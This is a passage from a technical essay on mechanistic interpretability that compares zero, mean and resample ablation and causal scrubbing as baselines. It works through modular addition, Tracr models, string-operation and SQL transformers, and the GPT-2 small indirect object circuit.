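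The model tracks the variable's type in two steps. An attention head first copies the variable's name, for example `current`, onto the token `set()`. At the end of the prompt, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. Variable names differ between pairs of prompts but not within them, so patching between the two prompts in a pair leaves the copied name in place, and the experiment misses the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that paired patching made good scores much easier to reach but produced circuits they considered unsatisfying, so they switched to means over the pretraining data.

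Their example is a strong argument against close pairing, though not against resampling. If the donor came from a different pair, the variable name would differ too, and removing the first step would do visible damage.

### Causal scrubbing

In the examples so far, the experimenter uses one reference distribution for every component. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter chooses donors separately for each component, based on what an explanation claims that component does. Redwood Research treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be resampled without changing the model's behaviour, and tests it by resampling those activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

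Suppose the explanation claims that component $c$ matters only through some property $h_c(x)$ of the input. The experimenter then draws the donor $x'$ at random from $D$, subject to

$$h_c(x') = h_c(x).$$

If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, the substituted input doesn't have to match in any respect, so this step is ordinary resample ablation. The full method works backwards from the output, repeating the substitution for the components that feed into each one. By the end, different parts of the network are running on different prompts that match only in the respects that are important under the explanation.

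In Wang and colleagues' explanation of the indirect object task, for example, Duplicate Token Heads signal the position of the repeated name. For the John-and-Mary prompt, an eligible donor is "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Gary gave a drink to", where the first name is again the repeated one. The same sentence with "Nora gave" is not eligible, because it repeats the second name. For a Name Mover Head the relevant property is the answer, so "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom handed a ring to" is an eligible donor. If inserting the head's output from that prompt lowered the score for "Mary", the head would be carrying something besides the name.

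In the linear account, two independent draws that share the same value of $h$ differ only by the variation within that group. The expected squared change is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid h)\big].$$

Suppose a component writes $+2$ when the first name is repeated and $-2$ when the second is, equally often, plus a name-dependent term with variance 0.25. Its total variance is 4.25, so unrestricted resampling gives an expected squared change of 8.5. Resampling only from prompts with the repeated name in the same place reduces this to 0.5. If an explanation captures what the component does, resampling among prompts that match on the property it identifies should produce a similarly large drop. Matching on an unrelated property would leave the figure at 8.5.

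The experimenter must also decide whether all the irrelevant components should take their values from the same donor prompt. Using one donor keeps their activations consistent with each other, but the circuit then competes with a coherent signal from the wrong prompt. Using separate donors breaks correlations that the network may depend on, so a hypothesis must be more specific to pass the test. Both experiments are reasonable, and a hypothesis that fails with separate donors might still pass with one.

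Causal scrubbing still requires choosing $D$. If every prompt in $D$ should be followed by a name, replacing activations with those from another prompt in $D$ can't show which components determine that a name comes next.

### Averages over general text

Gao and colleagues take $D$ to be the pretraining distribution, which for their models is Python code. They replace each deleted node's activation with its mean over that data, using the same value at every token position. Their nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and single reads from and writes to the residual stream. An algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss of 0.15 on the task when all other nodes are frozen at their means.

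They compare mean ablation with the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires the model to tolerate any value that an irrelevant node takes in pretraining, not only its mean. In early experiments this standard was much harder to meet, even when they dropped the conditions on relevant nodes. So their circuits leave out nodes that can be fixed at their mean without hurting performance on the task, but setting those nodes to values from random code might still hurt it.

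They argue that the loss isn't serious. Mean ablation may push the network off-distribution, but this matters only if the circuit still depends on the nodes outside it. An unnatural value should then hurt performance far more often than it helps. Mean ablation also removes variation that the model may need. To guard against that, they ablated each circuit and left the rest of the model running, which severely damaged performance on the task.

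I would give the first argument less weight than they do, because the search chooses nodes by how well the model performs with the other nodes frozen at their means. Even if an unnatural constant rarely helps, a search over a huge number of possible circuits may find the cases where it does. The check on the circuit shows that the model needs the circuit's nodes, but not that the frozen nodes were unimportant.

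Some outputs hardly vary even across all the training data. In a circuit that closes strings with the right kind of quotation mark, the attention head's query (the vector that helps determine which tokens it attends to) is almost constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at a constant value on the pretraining data, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much. A search that ablates with pretraining means could therefore leave such a channel out of the circuit with little effect on the loss, even though the head needs a query to work.

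It would help to know how much the average depends on the text used to compute it. Adler, Byers and Crovella's *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they calculated its average attention to every other token. They used these averages and the model's weights to predict the token's average residual stream vector at each layer, then compared the predictions with averages measured on separate text.

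They did this with OpenWebText and FineWeb (both collections of web pages), Wikipedia articles, and books published before 1919. The scores below are cosine similarities with the true averages on OpenWebText, where 1 means the directions match perfectly. For the baseline in the last row, they ran each token through the model by itself.

| Source of the attention averages | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B |
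|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 0.910 | 0.830 |
| FineWeb | 0.900 | 0.815 |
| Wikipedia | 0.846 | 0.777 |
| Books before 1919 | 0.826 | 0.743 |
| No surrounding text | 0.799 | 0.686 |

Adler and colleagues describe this as strong generalisation. Every corpus beats the baseline, but the baseline is already high. In GPT-2 small, OpenWebText improves on it by 0.111 and FineWeb by 0.101, but the old books by only 0.027, about a quarter as much. In Gemma-2 2B, the books keep about 40% of the improvement. This suggests that two samples of modern web text are close to interchangeable for this purpose, and that a change of genre makes a noticeable difference.

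The evidence is weaker still for mean ablation. Adler and colleagues subtract the average over all tokens from both the predictions and the true values before calculating the scores. That average is the part most relevant to a baseline that uses one constant for all tokens, so the scores don't show whether it changes between corpora. The researchers also predict the contents of the residual stream, which is a sum over many components, and two components' means could shift in opposite directions without affecting it. The texts are all English prose. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a large difference between a mean over OpenWebText and a mean over ABC prompts.

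A separate experiment did insert averages into running Pythia models, but it took all of them from OpenWebText. These averages depend on which tokens occur in the context but not on their order. Inserting them did almost no damage for roughly the first hundred training steps, after which the damage grew. The study didn't test the choice of reference distribution directly, which would require ablating the same components with means from several corpora and comparing the damage.

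### Positions, the first token and prompts of unequal length

After choosing the texts, the experimenter must decide whether to take a separate mean at each position or one mean over all positions. In the John-and-Mary prompt, a name comes next at four of the 14 positions (after "When", "and", the comma and the final "to"). Suppose a component writes 5.0 at those four positions and nothing at the others. Mean ablation with a separate mean at each position would keep the 5.0 at the final "to". A pooled mean would replace the component's output with $4 \times 5.0 / 14 \approx 1.4$ at every position, including after "gave", where no name comes next.

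Pooling therefore removes differences between positions as well as differences between prompts. In early layers, the differences between positions come mostly from token identity. Adler and colleagues measured how much of the variance in GPT-2 small's residual stream is explained by which token is at the position, giving every coordinate equal weight. The share was 90% at the input and about 25% by the last layer. Pooled mean ablation of an early component may do damage simply because later layers no longer receive information about which token is at each position. Using a separate mean for each token type would avoid this, as long as the experimenter doesn't want to count token identity as part of what the component does.

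The marker that begins every input needs separate treatment here, as it did in Li and Janson's zero ablation. A component's output at the marker is constant and can be very different from its output elsewhere, and heads attend to the marker more than to any other position. Adler and colleagues found that it received 40% of all attention in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B, and 65% in two Llama models.

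Using a separate mean for each position avoids this problem, because the mean at the first position is the usual output there. A pooled mean can be far too large for the ordinary tokens and far too small for the marker, which many heads read from. If a component writes 100 at the marker and 1 at each of the 14 tokens that follow, its pooled mean is $(100 + 14)/15 = 7.6$. Over 512 tokens the pooled mean would be about 1.2, so ablation would barely affect the ordinary tokens but would still remove almost all of the marker's value. It is safer to leave the first position out of both the average and the ablation.

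A mean for each position also assumes that each position plays the same role in every prompt. Wang and colleagues arrange this by using only single-token names, places and objects, so that prompts from one template always have the same length. A two-token name would shift everything after it by one position. With such names, one could match positions by their role in the sentence ("the second mention of the repeated name", "the last token") instead of counting from the start. For resample ablation, one could use only donor prompts with the same number of tokens. If the experimenter pads shorter prompts with filler tokens, the average needs to exclude them.

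In open-ended text, positions have no fixed roles to match. Position 10 of a random web page may hold any kind of word, so the mean activation there keeps little information beyond the position itself. After the first few tokens, it should be close to the mean pooled over all positions. This was part of Park and colleagues' difficulty in studying mathematical reasoning.

### How many prompts go into the mean

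A mean over a small sample still contains traces of the particular prompts in it. If the experimenter averages over $n$ independent donors, then in the linear account the expected squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta(x'_i) - \delta(x)\Big)^2\Big] = \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big).$$

With $n = 1$ this is $2\sigma^2$, the result for resample ablation. As $n$ grows it approaches $\sigma^2$, the result for an exact mean. So a mean over a handful of prompts acts partly like a resample ablation, and it can push the model towards the names in those prompts.

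According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues averaged around seven examples for each template, which gives $1.14\sigma^2$. That seems close enough to the exact mean for a single component in a linear model. Testing a whole circuit is more demanding, because it replaces many components at once and their averages can all contain traces of the same few names. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness kept rising as they added prompts to the average.

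Finer conditioning makes the sampling problem worse, since every template, position or kind of token needs enough examples of its own. Seven examples for each of 15 templates requires 105 prompts. Adler and colleagues, who average attention for each pair of tokens, ignore any pair that occurs together fewer than 20 times. Even with a large sample of web text, this discards 53% of the pairs in GPT-2 small, although those pairs account for only 3% of the attention.

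## Ablating algorithmic models: where the baselines agree and where they do not

The choice of baseline should matter least in the network that adds modulo 113, because Nanda and colleagues worked out its algorithm in enough detail to predict what each baseline does to it. The prediction holds for some parts of the network and fails badly for others.

### How the network adds

The network first turns each number $a$ into the pair $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is one of the five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the pairs for $a$ and $b$ using the identity

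$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v,$$

with $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, the output weights compare the sum with every possible answer $c$. The logit for $c$ is approximately

$$L_c(a,b) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of frequency $k$. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

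The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores $-0.990$. With equal weights, the two scores add up to 0.008 for the wrong answer and 2 for the right one.

This formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues used it in place of the network's own logits, the loss fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. (The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$.)

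They also tested the account by ablation, removing what the algorithm should not need and then what it should.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas, each using one frequency | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ terms in the neurons | $5.54 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |
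| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read from the MLP | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, behaved the same way. Removing the key frequencies from their logits raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies instead lowered it to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

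The losses of 5.27 and above are higher than the loss from an even guess. After the ablation, the network still assigns more probability to some answers than to others, but these differences have little to do with the right answer. An uneven guess that contains no information about the answer always has a higher average loss than an even one.

### Why zero and mean ablation nearly coincide

When Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the logits, zero ablation and mean ablation were the same operation. For any one answer, the logits over all inputs form a 113 by 113 grid, and a Fourier transform splits this grid into a constant and a set of waves. Every wave averages to zero over the grid, so setting a wave to zero also sets it to its mean.

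The same holds for a component that carries the whole sum. Fix $b$ and $c$. As $a$ runs from 0 to 112, the value of $a+b-c$ modulo 113 takes every value from 0 to 112 exactly once. The average of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over $a$ is therefore zero, for the same reason that the rotations for a single number average to zero. This is true for every $b$, so

$$\frac{1}{113^2}\sum_{a,b}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = 0 \quad \text{for every answer } c.$$

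In an idealised network whose logits follow the formula exactly, the average logit for each of the 113 answers is zero. Zero ablation and mean ablation of the component that carries the sum therefore both leave 113 equal logits, which give a uniform distribution over the answers and a loss of 4.73.

The five frequencies also rank in the same order under all three baselines. The contribution of frequency $k$ to a logit has mean zero and variance $\alpha_k^2/2$, so the expected squared change in the logit is $\alpha_k^2/2$ under zero and mean ablation and $\alpha_k^2$ under resampling.

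The argument doesn't require the mean to be exactly zero. Adding the same number to all 113 logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the mean only has to contribute equally to every logit. In modular addition it does, because each answer is correct for exactly 113 of the 12,769 inputs.

The zero and mean baselines also nearly agree for multiplication modulo 113. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition using the discrete logarithm, which gives each non-zero number a position on a circle so that multiplying numbers adds their positions. The cancellation then works as before for the numbers 1 to 112. But if the inputs include 0, the product is 0 for 225 of the 12,769 pairs, while every other product occurs 112 times. Unlike a vector of zeros, a mean over all pairs would therefore slightly favour the answer 0.

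### Resampling leaves a confident wrong answer

If the experimenter replaces the output of the component that carries the sum with its output on another problem, drawn at random, the network gives the answer to that other problem. For example, if the input is $20 + 30$ and the replacement comes from $40 + 45$, the network outputs 85 with the same confidence as it normally outputs 50.

The loss this causes follows from how good the intact network is. A loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ means that all the wrong answers together receive a probability of about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. If they share it evenly, each of the 112 gets about $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$, and

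$$-\ln(2.1 \times 10^{-9}) \approx 20.0.$$

An uneven split makes the average loss higher. The donor has the same sum as the original problem once in 113 draws, which lowers the minimum to about 19.8.

| Baseline | Output after ablation | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | an even guess | 1 in 113 | 4.73 |
| Mean | an even guess | 1 in 113 | 4.73 |
| Resample | the donor's sum | 1 in 113 | at least 19.8 |

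The three baselines agree perfectly on accuracy, but resampling is at least four times as damaging as the other two when measured by loss, even though all three remove the same information. Li and Janson call the extra damage spoofing. Here it grows as the intact network improves, because a better network assigns more probability to the donor's answer.

Even accuracy can depend on the baseline when the ablated component carries only part of the answer. Suppose a network has just two equally weighted frequencies, 14 and 35, and frequency 35 is ablated. Under zero or mean ablation, frequency 14 still gives a score of 1 to the right answer and 0.998 to the answer that is 8 too high. The right answer narrowly scores highest, so accuracy stays at 100% in the idealised network. Resample ablation can instead replace frequency 35 with its value on a problem whose sum is 8 higher. The right answer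 then scores $1 - 0.990 = 0.010$, the answer that is 8 too high scores $0.998 + 1 = 1.998$, and the network gets the problem wrong.

### Constants in the trained network

Unlike the idealised network, the trained one has constants that matter, most obviously in its neurons. These are ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so any neuron that ever fires has a positive mean output.

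As a rough example, suppose a neuron receives $\cos\theta$ with $\theta$ spread evenly around the circle. Its mean output is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$, its mean square is 0.25 and its variance is 0.149. In the linear account, the expected squared change is then 0.25 for zero ablation, 0.149 for mean ablation and 0.297 for resampling, so it is about 1.7 times as large for zero ablation as for mean ablation.

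The three baselines would still rank the neurons in the same order if all the neurons had outputs of this shape and differed only in scale, because the ratio of $\mu$ to $\sigma$ would be the same for each.

The constants can also cancel when the experimenter ablates a whole group of neurons. Suppose each neuron in a group for frequency $k$ responds most strongly at its own angle $\phi_n$ and raises the logits by an amount proportional to $\cos(w_k c - \phi_n)$. Its mean output tilts the logits towards answers near that angle. If the angles are evenly spaced around the circle, the tilts add up to zero:

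$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sum_n \cos(w_k c - \phi_n) = 0 \quad \text{for every } c.$$

So zero and mean ablation would differ for a single neuron but agree for the whole group. With the 100 components that each had a small mean of the same sign, the difference instead grew with the number ablated.

Nanda and colleagues directly compared zero and mean ablation once, on the skip connection around the MLP, which carries the residual stream past the MLP to the output. Zero ablation raised the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $9.12 \times 10^{-7}$, and mean ablation raised it to $7.25 \times 10^{-7}$. Neither affected accuracy. The increase is nearly 40% larger with zero ablation, but both losses are so close to zero that the difference has no practical importance. This is weak evidence for the general claim, because any sensible baseline will look harmless on a path that the network hardly uses.

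The baselines give different results for the skip connection around the attention heads. Zero-ablating it raised the loss to 19.1. Mean and resample ablation would change nothing, because the network produces its answer at the third position, where the token is always "=". The connection therefore always carries the same vector there, the embedding of "=" plus the embedding of the third position, and both methods would replace that vector with an identical one.

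One of the simplest trained transformers contains a path that looks indispensable under zero ablation and irrelevant under the other two baselines. Both results are correct, because the path carries no information about $a$ or $b$, but the MLP depends on the path's constant output, which acts much like a bias term for the MLP's neurons.

Zeroing all four attention heads gave a loss of 24.3, which is also far above the loss for an even guess. Information about $a$ and $b$ can reach the third position only through the heads, so without them the network gives the same logits on every problem and gets 113 of the 12,769 right. The loss shows that these fixed logits strongly favour a few answers. The MLP is receiving an input unlike any in training, and its output happens to produce this strong preference.

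Mean ablation of all four heads would also make the logits the same for every input, so accuracy over all inputs would again be 1 in 113. The loss would be at least 4.73, with any excess depending on how the MLP responds to the average input. Resampling all four heads from one donor reproduces the donor's computation exactly, because the skip connection is constant, and the loss is at least 19.8. Zero ablation therefore produces an even guess in the idealised network but not in the trained one, where the damage is comparable to the minimum for resampling.

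### A compiled model with two correct circuits

X-Proportion, the Tracr model that outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x", illustrates how such a constant affects circuit discovery. Given the input "y, x, z, x, w", it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing, so the circuit can only involve four nodes: the input, the first MLP, the attention head in the second layer, and the output. The disputed edge goes from the input directly to this attention head. Miller and colleagues inspected the program and found that the head uses only each token's position from this edge. It presumably needs the positions to average over earlier characters and ignore later ones.

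These positions are the same on every input, so $\mu$ contains everything the head uses from this edge. That is why the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Mean ablation preserves the positions if the experimenter takes a separate mean for each one. With a mean pooled across positions, the edge would have to be in the circuit, as under zero ablation.

This edge had already affected a published benchmark. Arthur Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, used X-Proportion and a second Tracr model, Reverse, to test three methods of finding circuits:

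- ACDC works backwards through the network and ablates each edge in turn.
- Subnetwork Probing learns which nodes to ablate by gradient descent, trying to ablate as many as it can while keeping the KL divergence low.
- Head Importance Scoring estimates the effect of ablating each node from gradients, without running every ablation.

All three methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but the reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues treated as correct contained the edges needed under zero ablation. The methods were therefore penalized for missing an edge that they could not detect, because it has no effect under resampling.

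Miller and colleagues replaced the reference circuit with the one needed under resample ablation, and all three methods then recovered it perfectly for both models. They also changed Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring to work on edges. The earlier versions scored nodes and included every edge between two important nodes, even if the edge was unimportant, so this change may explain part of the improvement in those two methods. ACDC already worked on edges, so its result is clearer evidence that the baseline caused the earlier errors.

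Miller and colleagues conclude that the task is underspecified until someone decides whether it includes working out the positions. If it does, the zero-ablation circuit is the right one, and if the positions are taken as given, the resampling circuit is. The disagreement can't come from a misunderstanding of the model, because the program is completely known here.

### One network trained on ten operations

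X-Proportion and the addition network each do one task, whereas *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) studied a transformer trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. The model has 58 million parameters, with six encoder and six decoder layers. Six of the operations are unary, meaning that they change one string. For example, "reverse" turns "G1 T1 X1 J1" into "J1 X1 T1 G1". The other four are binary, meaning that they take two strings. For example, "append" joins them.

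For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask that selects which individual neuron activations to keep and which to ablate. The training objective favored matching the full network's output and keeping as few activations as possible. They did this once with zeros as the replacement and once with means. Each mean was taken over all token positions, using only inputs that use that operation.

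A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit's output probabilities match the network's exactly. With mean ablation, the unary circuits scored above 0.94 on their own operations, and the binary circuits scored between 0.90 and 0.99. Zero ablation gave very similar results for the binary operations but not for the unary ones, where patterns found with mean ablation were absent.

The circuits were similar in size under the two baselines, and ranking the operations by circuit size gave almost the same order. But the circuits often contained different neurons, especially for the unary operations. Even some highly faithful zero-ablation circuits differed in this way. Random variation in mask training probably doesn't explain the difference, because under each baseline, masks trained from different random seeds converged on the same circuit.

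Circuit size may be one reason for the split between unary and binary operations. The unary circuits are smaller, so more of the network runs on replacement values, and the choice of those values matters more. Their size depends partly on the experimenters' final settings, which penalised large circuits ten times as heavily for the unary operations as for the binary ones. In a separate test on the unary operation "repeat", reducing the penalty tenfold increased the share of activations kept from 20% to 32%. So the split may be due to the penalty as well as the operations themselves.

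The mean activations of a network that performs ten operations also contain more information. The mean over inputs with the instruction "copy" still encodes the operation, just as GPT-2 small's means over the ABC prompts encode that a name comes next. A circuit tested with these means therefore doesn't have to read the instruction, as it would if tested with zeros.

This may affect one of the main results in *Circuit Compositions*. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the "copy" circuit on inputs that asked for "swap", it mostly went on copying. Its faithfulness was 0.64 over the whole output but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols. They take this to mean that the circuit keeps its original function. But they kept the "copy" means as replacement values, so everything outside the circuit still carried the "copy" signal. Using means from the "swap" inputs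 would help show whether the circuit itself or the replacement values caused the copying.

### Translating requests into SQL

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) moved closer to ordinary language by further training small language models to translate requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, "show me the type and date from the orders table" becomes "SELECT type, date FROM orders". The output follows formal rules, but the models had learned general text first, so they are only partly algorithmic.

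The smallest model has 33 million parameters and two layers with 16 attention heads each. To choose which heads to keep, Harrasse and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge took its value from a corrupted prompt. They then ablated the other heads with zeros or means and measured the remaining accuracy.

The table shows their results for this model. The heads kept and the accuracy under zero ablation come from their main results, where the replacement value appears to be zero. The figures for random heads and mean ablation come from their appendices. They trained separate copies of the model on basic requests and on requests that also ask for totals and averages.

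| Training requests | Test requests | Heads kept, zero | Accuracy, zero | Accuracy, random heads | Heads kept, mean | Accuracy, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic | basic | 14 of 32 | 85.4% | 54.6% | 4 | 93.7% |
| with totals | basic | 19 | 97.6% | 82.8% | 5 | 93.8% |
| with totals | with sorting | 16 | 74.6% | 57.8% | 1 | 99.0% |
| with totals | with totals | 18 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 5 | 73.4% |

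The chosen heads did clearly better than random sets of similar size under zero ablation. Mean ablation produced much smaller circuits, but they did no better than random ones. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that zero ablation more reliably identifies the components that matter for the task.

If random heads do as well as chosen ones under mean ablation, the test can't distinguish good circuits from bad ones in this setting. That could be because the output has a rigid format, so the heads' average output already provides much of what the model needs. It doesn't follow that zero ablation picks out the right heads, since a head may be essential under zero ablation only because of its constant, as the skip connection in the addition network is.

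The 99.0% score for a single head is hard to explain. Table and column names differ from prompt to prompt, only attention heads can bring them from the prompt to the output, and a mean over many prompts contains no particular names. So one head should not be enough, unless the score gives a lot of credit for the fixed parts of the query.

The baselines differed less when Harrasse and colleagues ablated larger parts of the models. On the more complex requests, replacing an entire layer's output with either zeros or means ruined performance. Replacing only the MLP outputs with means was harmless in some simpler cases, but not when the requests included totals and averages. More complex requests depend more on the part of the output that varies between requests, which would explain why the mean is no longer an adequate substitute.

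### Compiled circuits against discovered ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) wrote three strict statistical tests and used them to compare two compiled circuits with four found in trained transformers.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. In the independence test, the experimenter removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score is still related to the full model's. The minimality test checks the circuit for unnecessary edges. To estimate the effect of removing an unnecessary edge, the experimenter adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges, and measures the change.

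| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (filling in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (completing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

This fits the contrast between algorithmic models and language models, but only indirectly, because Shi and colleagues compared circuits rather than baselines. The two common replacement values they describe are zeros and the outputs from a paired prompt with a few key words changed. Comparing these values fairly would require running every test on each circuit with both.

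The result of the minimality test in particular can depend on the baseline. For example, the position edge in X-Proportion is necessary under zero ablation but unnecessary under resample ablation.

Compiled models have one advantage in such tests: the compiler produces only what the program needs, so there is little outside the circuit for the circuit to depend on. If later layers don't use a node's output, replacing it with zeros, a mean or its output on another input makes no difference. In a trained network, the parts outside a proposed circuit usually still contribute something, and the baseline determines how much of this contribution remains.

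### When agreement should be expected

Zero and mean ablation should agree when the component's mean has no effect on later layers. In modular addition, this follows for the final sum because all answers are equally common, but it doesn't follow for tokens and positions that are the same in every input, even in the same network. A formally defined task therefore doesn't guarantee that the two baselines agree, and the experimenter has to check what the particular component or edge carries.

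The baselines agree more easily on the *ranking* of components. In the linear account, they do so if the ratio of $\mu$ to $\sigma$ is similar across components, because zero ablation then exaggerates the importance of each by about the same factor.

**Mean and resample ablation** treat constants the same way if both use the same reference distribution and the mean is computed separately for each position. They should give the same accuracy when the component carries the entire answer, since neither preserves any information about it. Resampling will usually give a higher loss, and the difference is largest for the most accurate networks. If the component carries only part of the answer, a resampled value can outweigh the parts that are still correct, so accuracy may differ as well.

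For a whole circuit, agreement between baselines also depends on how many tasks the network performs and how much of the network the experimenter ablates. A network with one task doesn't need to represent which task it is doing, so its mean activations can't reveal the task. A circuit that contains everything the output depends on should get the same score with any baseline.

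## GPT-2 small: how the baseline changes the indirect object circuit

Miller and colleagues could read the program behind X-Proportion, so they knew which circuit they should find with each baseline. GPT-2 small was trained on general text and has no such program, so researchers have to infer its circuits from ablations. The baseline can therefore affect both the circuit they find and the score they give it.

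### The circuit and the test behind its 87%

Wang and colleagues sort the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", Duplicate Token Heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads detect the same thing by a longer route. S-Inhibition Heads, including 8.6, carry the result to the last position, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary". Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little until the Name Movers are ablated.

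Wang and colleagues found these heads by replacing activations along one path at a time with activations from an ABC prompt, which has three unrelated names. In Miller and colleagues' terms, this is resample ablation of edges. To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation of nodes instead, replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads on each clean prompt with means over ABC prompts. They also replaced the outputs of the circuit's own heads with means, except at the token positions where those heads have a role in the circuit. They left the MLPs running because they treated them as part of the path between heads. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's value.

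The search and the test can give different results for the same head. Suppose a head's output hurts performance only when it is inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream. Resampling that output would make the head look important in the search, but fixing the output at its mean might change nothing in the test.

### What changes the score

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit as it was and changed the details of the test.

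| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score | Part of the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging over them | lower; significant for nodes ($p = 0.00001$) but not for edges | yes |
| Average over more ABC prompts | higher | yes |
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | substantially higher | no |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | lower | no |
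| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | substantially higher | no |
| Use prompts that repeat the first name, not the second | higher | no |

With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who describe their circuit in terms of edges and positions.

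**Resampling and the number of prompts.** In a linear model, resampling would not lower this score at all. The logit difference can move up or down, so donors that raise it would cancel donors that lower it. With $\Delta_F(x; \tilde{a})$ for the circuit's logit difference when the ablated heads have the value $\tilde{a}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\Delta_F(x;\, a(x'))\big] = \Delta_F(x;\, \mu).$$

The factor of two derived earlier applies to the squared change, which ignores direction. So if the donors and the mean come from the same distribution, a consistently lower score under resampling suggests that the nonlinear parts of the network cause the difference.

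Normalisation could produce this result. As an illustration, suppose the circuit's signal has a squared length of 1 in the final residual stream, and the varying part of the other heads' outputs also has a squared length of 1, in other directions. The full stream then has length $\sqrt{2}$, so normalisation multiplies the signal by $1/\sqrt{2}$. Resampling the other heads leaves the length unchanged. Averaging them over $n$ prompts reduces their varying part to a squared length of about $1/n$, so the signal is now multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+1/n}$. A circuit that preserved its signal exactly would score

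$$100\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+1/n}}.$$

This is 100% for resampling ($n=1$), 132% for an average over seven prompts and 141% for an average over a hundred. The model is very crude, and a real circuit also loses some of its signal. But it would explain why resampling scores lower than the mean, why the score rises with the number of prompts, and how a score can exceed 100%. One could test this explanation by fixing every normalisation at its full-model scale and repeating the comparison.

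Edge ablation removes more than node ablation because it also cuts any connections the circuit doesn't list between its own heads, yet the score goes up. Either some of those connections work against the right name, or the values that replace them strengthen the rest of the signal. Either way, the increase isn't evidence that the circuit describes the model better.

The circuit's score depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 5.0 and 1.0. Wang and colleagues average first, which gives $3.0/3.25 = 92\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 83% and 200%, which average to 142%. The second method gives great weight to prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01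 and the circuit's is 1.5, that prompt scores 15,000%. Miller and colleagues found several prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

The middle half of the prompts, which excludes these outliers, still covers a range of up to 50 percentage points. Even with a single fixed baseline, the circuit therefore matches the model reasonably well on average but is much too strong on some prompts and much too weak on others. Miller and colleagues argue that a good explanation should have a small spread as well as a good average, because a good average can result partly from errors that cancel.

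The baseline had a significant effect for nodes but not for edges, and this pattern may be specific to this circuit. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model without MLPs. For edges in that circuit, mean ablation gave significantly higher scores than resampling.

The 87% is therefore hard to compare with another circuit's score unless both were measured with exactly the same ablation method. A lower score under resampling also doesn't show that the circuit is missing a head, since every test used the same 26 heads.

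### How large the circuit has to be

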